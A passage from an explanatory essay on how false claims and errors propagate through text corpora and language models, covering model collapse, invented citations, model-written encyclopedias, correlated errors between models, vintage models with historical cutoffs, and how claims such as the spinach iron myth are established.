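Later work mostly supports this reply but makes it less reassuring. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement for data that follow a bell curve, and argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) note that the exact minimum ratio of human to synthetic (machine-generated) data is still an open question. They prove new guarantees because an earlier bound can become uninformative for data with very many dimensions, such as language.

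*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Such a model may still be useful, so this doesn't contradict the finding that accumulating data keeps errors bounded. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that training a small Llama model on accumulated synthetic data for math problems strengthened skills it already had and weakened those it had barely learned. An average score can hide this uneven effect.

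### Why keeping old text does not keep out falsehoods

Losing rare content and spreading false claims are separate problems. Chance removes rare truths and rare falsehoods alike, and a corpus could lose every obscure dialect word without gaining a false statement. Another corpus could keep every old text and still fill up with copies of the MacMasters story.

Suppose that, in the simple model, writers keep the old statements and in each round add rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones, equal in number to a share g of the record's current size. The false share then follows the same equation as before, with a = g/(1 + g). Keeping the old text slows the change, but the false share still settles at m/(m + c).

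This differs from the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the errors behave differently. In their simplified case, the new errors are random and tend to cancel out, whereas in the simple model, rewriting without correction always pushes the record in one direction, and later writers copy the result. The old texts still help in another way, by giving people something to check the copies against, which may raise c. Shailor's patent was available throughout the ten years of the toaster hoax, but it made no difference until somebody looked at it.

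### A phrase that means nothing

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to make images of very small things. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but in April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two unrelated accidents. The journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns in the 1950s, and the software that digitized them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

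Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

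This is good evidence that the error got into the models, but weaker evidence that models then put it into papers. The snippets came from the texts where the error began, so an ordinary request for help with a methods section might not have produced it. Retraction Watch (2025) also reports that most of the articles a fraud investigator found had authors from Iran, so some may contain the same translation error or have copied it from one another.

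Publishers responded slowly and inconsistently. A chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed out the phrase in a Springer Nature paper on PubPeer in November 2022, and the publisher retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper, about cellulose made by bacteria, as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. Developers could delete every training text that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

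### References to papers that nobody wrote

Invented references are easier to count than most false statements, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Even before chatbots, some references matched no known work because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21 percent of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

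Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported in *The Lancet* that 2,810 of them contained a total of 4,046 invented references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

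Both studies found the sharpest rise in invented references beginning in mid-2024, but their rates differ so much that the true number is very uncertain. HealthDay gives the Lancet audit's rate for late 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly 1 reference in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central in August 2025 is 0.27 percent, or 27 in 10,000. For the Lancet audit, Topaz's team classified references one by one and used AI to set aside those with only formatting differences. Zhao and colleagues measured a statistical excess, which could include real works that databases had become more likely to miss, although they consider their estimate a lower bound.

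Conferences in computer science show the same increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In that audit, the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The company GPTZero identified 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026).

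Most invented references also get past other safeguards. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent pass the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. This suggests that correction is far from automatic, but it doesn't give a value for c because some of the papers were only weeks or months old.

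Once published, an invented reference can begin to look real. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the education researcher Ben Williamson describes a manuscript, submitted to a journal he helps edit, that cited him for a paper he never wrote, "Education governance and datafication". When he searched for the title, he found it again, this time attributed to him and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, in a different journal. Zhao and colleagues likewise found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them, so a person who looks up such a reference may find an entry and assume that the paper exists.

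Made-up answers usually vary, so asking again often exposes them. The Williamson reference kept the same title, however, and Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes research that explains how this can happen. The models in that research combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, so two people could independently get the same invented title from a chatbot. If they cite it in published papers, a later model can learn the false reference from those papers.

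Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that references to nonexistent papers existed before anyone used language models, and discusses one such paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. Systems that take references only from a fixed, curated database can nearly eliminate these errors. Models that write citations from memory do much worse. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 of them, and the share of citations they invented ranged from 14 to 95 percent.

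An invented reference leaves the reader without a source to check, but the sentence it's attached to may still be true. A researcher may know a fact and ask a chatbot for something to cite. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common for a real paper to be cited for a claim it doesn't support. Those errors are less visible, and counting them is much harder because someone has to read both papers.

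### Encyclopedias written by a model

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its language model Grok writes. Much of it began as Wikipedia's text. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article about the weekday Monday matched 96 percent of Wikipedia's. An article on military theory, otherwise largely copied, cited the wrong chapter of Clausewitz.

Other companies' chatbots soon began to use Grokipedia. The *Guardian* asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, on subjects such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The *Guardian* looked for subjects on which this might happen, so the nine citations don't show how common it is. The marketing software company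 Ahrefs found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), so Wikipedia received about seventy times as many.

Not all of those 356,200 citations supported false statements, and a page copied accurately from Wikipedia is as accurate as the original. But the copy isn't a second source, and it can keep an error after Wikipedia's editors have fixed it.

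Grokipedia seems to have had almost no correction for part of 2026. Readers could suggest changes for the AI to review, but Lawfare found that it had basically stopped processing them in April. Masnick (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April*, quotes Lawfare's test. Its writers suggested adding that SpaceX had gone public, and their suggestion joined others that had been "in review" since the day after the June 12 offering. In the simple model, c was close to zero, but so was a, because the pages weren't changing. The errors already on the encyclopedia's 5.9 million pages remained, and other systems could still copy them.

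### When several models agree

People sometimes ask several chatbots the same question and trust the answer if they agree. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Both would be strong tests if the models' mistakes were independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used existing results for 349 models on one set of 12,032 questions and for 71 models on another set of 14,042.

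| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they chose among wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in its comparison got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did so on each of six others.

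Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options tempt people too. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and accurate models will agree with one another where the key is wrong. Both problems could exaggerate how often the models share real errors, but they are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

Shared mistakes make agreement less informative, but not worthless. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and random, they would both be right on 64 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent, so 98 percent of the answers they agreed on would be right. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so both are right on 72 percent and both wrong on 12 percent. If they picked the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those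 shared failures, 91 percent of their agreed answers would be right (0.72/0.792). That is better than the 80 percent for either model alone, but the risk of error is more than four times as high as with independent models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether the same statements were true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false statement is

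p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 percent of false statements and another accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, 0.5 percent of false statements would get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the models' answers, 2.1 percent would.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In one comparison, based on judgments read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and that rate rose slightly when the activity was read another way. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two were related. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only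 about as much independent information as two separate votes.

Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. In the worst case they report, 37 percent of the statements that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11 percent were. The check misses a shared error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, as they might with a falsehood they had both learned from the same texts.

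Shared mistakes also limit how well models can clean up the record, and models may come to share more of them as they train on one another's output. Developers already use models to filter training text. In the simple model, suppose that for one statement in ten, the checkers make the same mistakes as the writers and so never correct them. The other nine-tenths still settle at 20 percent false, but that tenth eventually becomes entirely false, so the overall share of false statements settles at 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 percent. Adding more checkers that share those mistakes would not lower this share, but checking some of the statements against measurements or original documents would.

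## Whether a model can get beyond the beliefs of its sources

A model that learns from mistaken texts tends to repeat their mistakes, and a second model trained on the same texts may agree with it. People learn from mistaken texts too, but some of them later discover that the texts were wrong. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that language models can't do this. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model in 1633, the year the Roman Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves around the sun. Its training text contains everything that anyone had published by then, and someone asks it about Galileo's view. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

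1. The texts of the time overwhelmingly put the Earth at the center of the universe.
2. A language model's answers depend on how often ideas appear in its training text.
3. The model has no other access to the truth, because it can't do experiments.
4. So it would reject Galileo's view as delusional.

Felin and Holweg add that the model couldn't distinguish Galileo's view, which only seemed delusional, from the delusional astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe, and would probably rate the astrology as more credible. They limit their argument to past and current AI, and grant that future systems might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they consider unique to people.

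### What a reader could have known in 1633

The Vatican Observatory, the Catholic Church's astronomical institute, discusses this thought experiment sympathetically. It compares the model's imagined verdict with the phrase "foolish and absurd in philosophy", which the Inquisition's advisers applied to the sun-centered theory in 1616, and agrees that many astronomical works before 1633 contained astrology. It doesn't count the texts on each side, but the first premise is very plausible as a claim about numbers, because scholars had been writing commentaries and textbooks based on Aristotle and Ptolemy for well over a thousand years.

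The number of texts is a poor guide to the evidence they contain. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the sun, so it should never look nearly full. The phases therefore ruled out Ptolemy's system. But they fit Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless Earth, as well as they fit Galileo's.

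There was also real evidence against Galileo. If the Earth moves around the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the others over the year, and nobody had detected this. Astronomers could explain the missing shift by supposing that the stars were extremely far away. But the stars appeared to have a measurable width, so at that distance they would have had to be enormous. The width was an optical effect that nobody understood yet. Galileo's favorite argument, that the Earth's motion causes the tides, was wrong.

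A careful reader of all these texts might have rejected Ptolemy and remained undecided between Brahe and Galileo. A model that only counted sentences would have chosen Ptolemy. If the imaginary model rejected Galileo, we wouldn't know whether it had counted sentences or weighed evidence, because in 1633 both could lead to that answer.

### Does a model answer by counting?

The second premise leaves out the prompt, though the frequencies that matter are those in similar contexts. The likely continuation is that the Earth stands still after "Ptolemy teaches that", but that it moves after a speech by Salviati, who defends Copernicus in Galileo's *Dialogue*.

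Rosco Hunter's reply to Felin and Holweg, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), rests on this point. Hunter asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. He then told it to act as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, and it suggested that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles. Hunter concludes that models can express beliefs that go beyond the evidence if asked to.

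His example refutes the claim that a model can only restate the consensus. But the second answer is no better supported than the first, and a model that will defend either view on request still needs a way to choose between them. Felin and Holweg made this complaint about Galileo and astrology.

Frequency isn't the only influence on the choice. When the errors were random, Krestnikov's small models assigned correct solutions more probability than their frequency alone would explain. The models showed no such preference when the errors followed one consistent rule, and Earth-centered astronomy was a consistent system that generations of astronomers had refined. The second premise is therefore wrong as a general account of language models, but it might still hold for Felin and Holweg's example.

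### Observations in the texts

The third premise overlooks that many texts contain observations as well as opinions, and that a reader can use the observations as evidence against the opinions of the people who made them. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's measurements of the positions of Mars to work out that it moves around the sun in an ellipse, although Brahe believed that the Earth stood still. Kepler's 1609 book on Mars printed some of those positions, so the imaginary model would have had them too.

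On the other hand, no text from 1633 recorded the yearly shift of the stars. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of it in 1838, and he needed a much better telescope than Galileo's. Felin and Holweg emphasize this kind of active search, in which people hold a belief that the existing data don't support and then produce the data. The Wright brothers, for example, divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, and so knew which experiments to do.

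Hunter agrees that a model that can't act on its surroundings can't produce new knowledge about them. But he points out that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model might learn to predict a suitable next action as it predicts a suitable next word. Some research teams already have AI systems plan experiments that robots carry out. Being unable to act would limit a person too, since someone locked in a library in 1633 couldn't have measured the shift of the stars. The third premise therefore describes how someone has set up a model rather than a permanent limit on it.

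### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Even without new observations, a corpus can imply something that none of its authors noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published an example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In people with Raynaud's syndrome, small arteries in the fingers and toes tighten in response to cold, and the skin turns white and numb. Swanson put together two sets of medical papers:

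1. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tended to have thicker blood than other people, platelets (the cells that help blood clot) that clumped more easily, and blood vessels that tightened too readily.
2. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to tighten.
3. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

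Researchers in the two fields hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no published paper that had made the connection, so anyone counting statements that linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome would have found none. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later developed a program called Arrowsmith, which helps people find such links by listing terms that two sets of papers share.

Felin and Holweg could accept this example, because they allow that a model can recombine the word associations it has learned. They doubt that it can do more than that. But the example shows that a recombination can be a new and useful medical hypothesis, so being limited to recombination is less restrictive than it sounds.

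Swanson's conclusion didn't follow logically from the papers. Thick blood might have been a side effect of the disease, unrelated to the attacks, or the oil's effect might have been too small to matter. Someone had to test fish oil on patients. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a randomized trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. The fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's syndrome didn't come from another disease, a difference Swanson's reasoning hadn't predicted.

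Trials matter even more when a program can produce hundreds of such hypotheses. Suppose that one in twenty is true, and that a trial gives a positive result for 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. A positive result raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 5 to 46 percent, and a second positive result, from an independent trial, raises it to 93 percent.

Historical archives may contain many unnoticed connections of this kind. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen describes using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode seventeenth-century letters. He expects that groups of historians working with such models would make many advances, which he says was not true a year earlier. He thinks the most important condition for choosing a problem is that someone can clearly prove or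 disprove a proposed solution.

### Models that know nothing after a chosen date

The thought experiment about 1633 is becoming a real experiment with vintage models, which are language models trained only on texts written before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training one on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A current model can't take this test because its training data includes the theory. Telling it to act as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably remove that information, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments*.

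The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how surprising it found later history. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated, for each one,

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / (length in bytes)

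Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. If the surprise for a 100-byte description rises by 0.2 bits per byte, the model assigns it a probability about a million times lower, since 2^(0.2 × 100) is about 1.05 million. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

This measures how predictable a description is, not whether the model could have foreseen the event. A single word may make an ordinary sentence about television or a newly independent country surprising. The rise also doesn't show that the date limit worked perfectly. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, found that surprise started rising before that year. The court chronicles that supply most of the model's text on the Qing dynasty end in 1820, because scholars didn't compile the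 next set until 1856. Surprise rose even in a comparison model whose training text included the test material.

Some later facts leak into the training text. An early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts may have come from books that a library dated wrongly, or from introductions that modern editors added to old books. Modern software for turning scanned pages into text can also add modern facts that aren't on the page, so Levine and colleagues avoided it.

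Wrong catalog dates can also let later text into a training set. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. The model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this information to later volumes of series that had started before 1913. The catalog had listed those volumes under the year of the first volume.

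Leaks were rare in tests of several models on 1,744 historical events. The tests checked whether the answers gave the correct year and some correct information beyond the question.

| Model | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% |

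When Luo and colleagues didn't require the correct year, talkie recalled 53.3 percent of the earlier events and 0.9 percent of the later ones. But these models also fail to recall most of the history they were supposed to learn, so a low figure for later events doesn't prove that their training text contained nothing about them. One leaked page about relativity might be enough to spoil a test of whether a model can rediscover it.

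### Attempts to rediscover modern physics

In a project called Machina Mirabilis, the independent researcher Michael Hla tried to get GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, to arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), drawing on a report in *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which led toward general relativity.

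The model occasionally had an interesting idea. For the photoelectric effect, it once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It usually produced plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Even its successes are hard to credit entirely to the model, because Hla knew which observations would turn out to matter. The elevator in particular was a large part of Einstein's own insight.

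These failures show little about what language models can do, because vintage models are very weak and a stronger model might succeed. On a set of difficult grade-school science questions used by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 got 23.9 percent right, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Talkie got 35.6 percent. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters as talkie, got 28.2 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, got 51.6 percent.

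Several things hold these models back besides the age of their ideas:

- They have much less text. The 13 trillion tokens that Felin and Holweg give for leading models of early 2024 are fifty times talkie's training text.
- Scanning errors spoil much of the text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on pages that ordinary software had transcribed learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.
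- The tests use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in an old-fashioned style, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 percent, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2 to 41.2.

Vintage models show signs of improving with size. Levine and colleagues showed them a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved few problems, but larger ones did better. One model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

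Larger vintage models would make a fairer test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models. Hla has trained *GPT-1905*, whose training texts stop just before Einstein's first papers on relativity and light quanta, but it's the same size as GPT-1900. Even a model like the original ChatGPT would be far weaker than the models now doing research in mathematics.

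### Zahavy's argument about new premises

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a larger language model would fail too. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. It shows a jump from experience to a set of basic assumptions, or axioms, and then logical steps from the axioms to statements that people can test. Zahavy relates this to three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, and deduction works out what follows from given rules. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. His argument goes like this:

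1. Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet.
2. He couldn't have deduced the axioms, because deduction begins with axioms.
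3. So he needed abduction. He imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no weight, and a person in an elevator accelerating through empty space, who would feel as if gravity were pulling down. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.
4. Language models can do induction and increasingly deduction, but they have no physical experience with which to simulate such situations. So they can't make the jump.

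Zahavy grants that a current model might derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He suggests adding a "world model", a program that simulates physical surroundings and lets an AI system act in them. The system could then cut the simulated elevator's cable and see what happens.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues supports part of this argument. According to Zhang, they gave an AI model for orbits many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each solar system instead of one law for all of them. Success at prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found the simple rule behind the data. This model was specialized, so the result doesn't show what a general language model would do if asked to look for a single law.

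The first two premises leave out another way to find axioms. Newton's theory agreed with nearly all the data, but it conflicted with special relativity because it made gravity act instantly across any distance. Zahavy accepts that an AI system might find a contradiction like this in the literature. The system could then propose many possible changes to the axioms, deduce what follows from each, and discard those that contradict known facts. Each proposal would be a guess, which the system could test without feeling anything. This might take far too long without Einstein's sense of which changes were promising, but that wouldn't make it structurally impossible.

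The fourth premise treats one physicist's way of working as a requirement for everybody. Einstein said that words played no role in his thinking, but the texts of 1907 contained many descriptions of falling, lifting and being thrown about in carriages. Whether a model can use such descriptions to imagine a new situation needs testing. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduce one test of whether models can infer hidden explanations for behavior, a capacity they call poorly understood.

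### Evidence from mathematics

Zahavy writes that his remedy is meant for physics but that the need for the jump is universal, including in mathematics, so a recent mathematical result is relevant to his argument. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed about eighty years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, in which the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute-force search. He adds that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein, whose breakthrough seemed to come from nowhere.

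Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported that AI systems had made some surprising advances but were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. AI systems have since proved much harder results. Experts had not known the answers, so these results refute the view that a language model can only restate what its sources believe. They also make it hard to maintain that such models only imitate the wording of arguments.

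These results are weaker evidence against Zahavy's argument. Erdős had already stated the question, and the usual axioms of mathematics determined what would count as an answer, whereas Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory and then choose new premises for it. Zahavy draws this distinction himself. A useful new abstraction inside a proof is a step toward a new premise, but nobody has yet shown a language model replacing the basic assumptions of a science with better ones.

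If a model did propose something new, it might be hard to tell. Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* that researchers can't verify that a model's finding is new when they can't search its training data, because a forgotten paper may already contain it. Vintage models help if their makers release the training texts, as Luo and colleagues did. For a mathematical proof, the problem affects only who gets the credit, since the proof is equally valid wherever the model got it.

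### Having a true idea and having grounds for it

Around 270 BC, the Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the sun. Archimedes mentioned the idea in a book, so it had been available in writing for nearly 1,900 years when the Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633. A language model at the time could easily have stated it, especially if asked for an unusual theory. This wouldn't have been much of an achievement, since the same model could also have produced a theory in which everything circles Jupiter.

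Hla's model raises the same problem. We recognize its remark about pulses of light as a near-miss because we know what Einstein wrote. A physicist reading all of its answers in 1900 would have found that remark among many failures, with no obvious reason to pick it. If a model makes a thousand guesses and one is right, the person who picks out the right one deserves much of the credit. To count as a discovery, the guess needs support that the other 999 lack.

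General relativity gained that support in stages. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein showed that his equations gave this figure without adjustment. The theory also predicted that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse in 1919 and measured shifts closer to Einstein's figure. If Newton's theory had been right, the photographs would probably have shown a smaller shift.

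A model with a 1911 cutoff that wrote down Einstein's equations could check them against the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had published decades earlier. It could also calculate how far starlight should bend near the Sun, but it couldn't confirm that prediction from its texts because nobody had yet taken the photographs needed to measure the bending.

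## What it takes to establish a claim found in writing

The evidence needed to establish a claim depends on what the claim is about. Astronomers confirmed Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight with photographs taken during an eclipse. Many people have read that spinach is unusually rich in iron, which a chemist can test by analyzing spinach. Many have also read that this belief is a mistake that began when a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point. Only documents can settle the claim about the decimal point, because it concerns what somebody once wrote.

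Establishing either claim takes evidence that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. People can get such evidence by measuring, experimenting, tracing a claim to its origin, making a prediction that could fail, or proving the claim.

### Measuring the iron

A German nutrition handbook from 1920 gave 445 milligrams of iron per 100 grams of dried spinach, according to *Spinach* (2010), a blog post by the hematologist Terence Hamblin. *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010), by the criminologist Mike Sutton, lists later results of 35.2 milligrams from 1936, 44.8 from 1938, 20.7 from 1946, and 34 and 44.6 from 2009. The highest is about twice the lowest, perhaps partly because spinach itself varies. *Assessment of Mineral Nutrient Efficiency in Genetically Diverse Spinach Accessions* found an almost threefold difference in iron content between varieties. But if dried spinach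 usually contained 445 milligrams, five teams over seven decades would probably not all have found about a tenth of that or less.

Whether spinach counts as rich in iron depends on whether it is compared with other foods by dry weight or as sold. *Dietetic Notes* (1908) lists the iron in 100 grams of dried food as 40.0 milligrams for spinach, 30.5 for cabbage and 9.3 for lentils, and warns readers to allow for the water in each food. Fresh spinach is more than 90 percent water, so 100 grams of it would contain less than 4 milligrams of iron. Shops sell lentils almost dry, so 100 grams of those would contain more than 8.

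Measuring the iron in a food also doesn't show how much of it the body absorbs. Sutton gives 6.43 milligrams of iron for a 180-gram serving of boiled spinach and 4.42 for a 170-gram hamburger. But *'Superfoods'* notes that spinach contains oxalates and phytic acid, which can reduce iron absorption. A 1935 newsletter reported that, according to chemists at the University of Wisconsin, the body could use only a quarter of the iron in spinach. Establishing whether spinach helps patients with anemia requires a trial in patients.

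### Who misplaced the decimal point?

In the 1981 Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*, Hamblin wrote that German chemists had found the misplaced decimal point in the 1930s. His article listed thirteen sources, but none for this claim. Many writers repeated it, and in December 2009 Sutton told the story in a lecture on how bad data mislead policymakers. The next day he began looking for the original source, expecting to need about half an hour. After several weeks he had found nothing earlier than Hamblin, who couldn't remember where he had read it. Sutton concluded that Hamblin had invented the decimal error.

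That conclusion was wrong too. The nutritionist Arnold Bender had suggested a misplaced decimal point in a lecture in 1972 and in a letter to the *Spectator* in 1977. Sutton later found these sources and credited the story to Bender in *The Spinach, Popeye, Iron, Decimal Error Myth is Finally Busted*. His first search had relied mainly on websites and scientific databases, so it would probably have missed an old lecture even if one had been given.

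An unsuccessful search is good evidence that a document does not exist only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose there is an even chance that the document exists. If a search has a 30 percent chance of finding it when it exists, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that it exists only to 41 percent (0.35/0.85). If the search has a 95 percent chance, the probability falls to about 5 percent.

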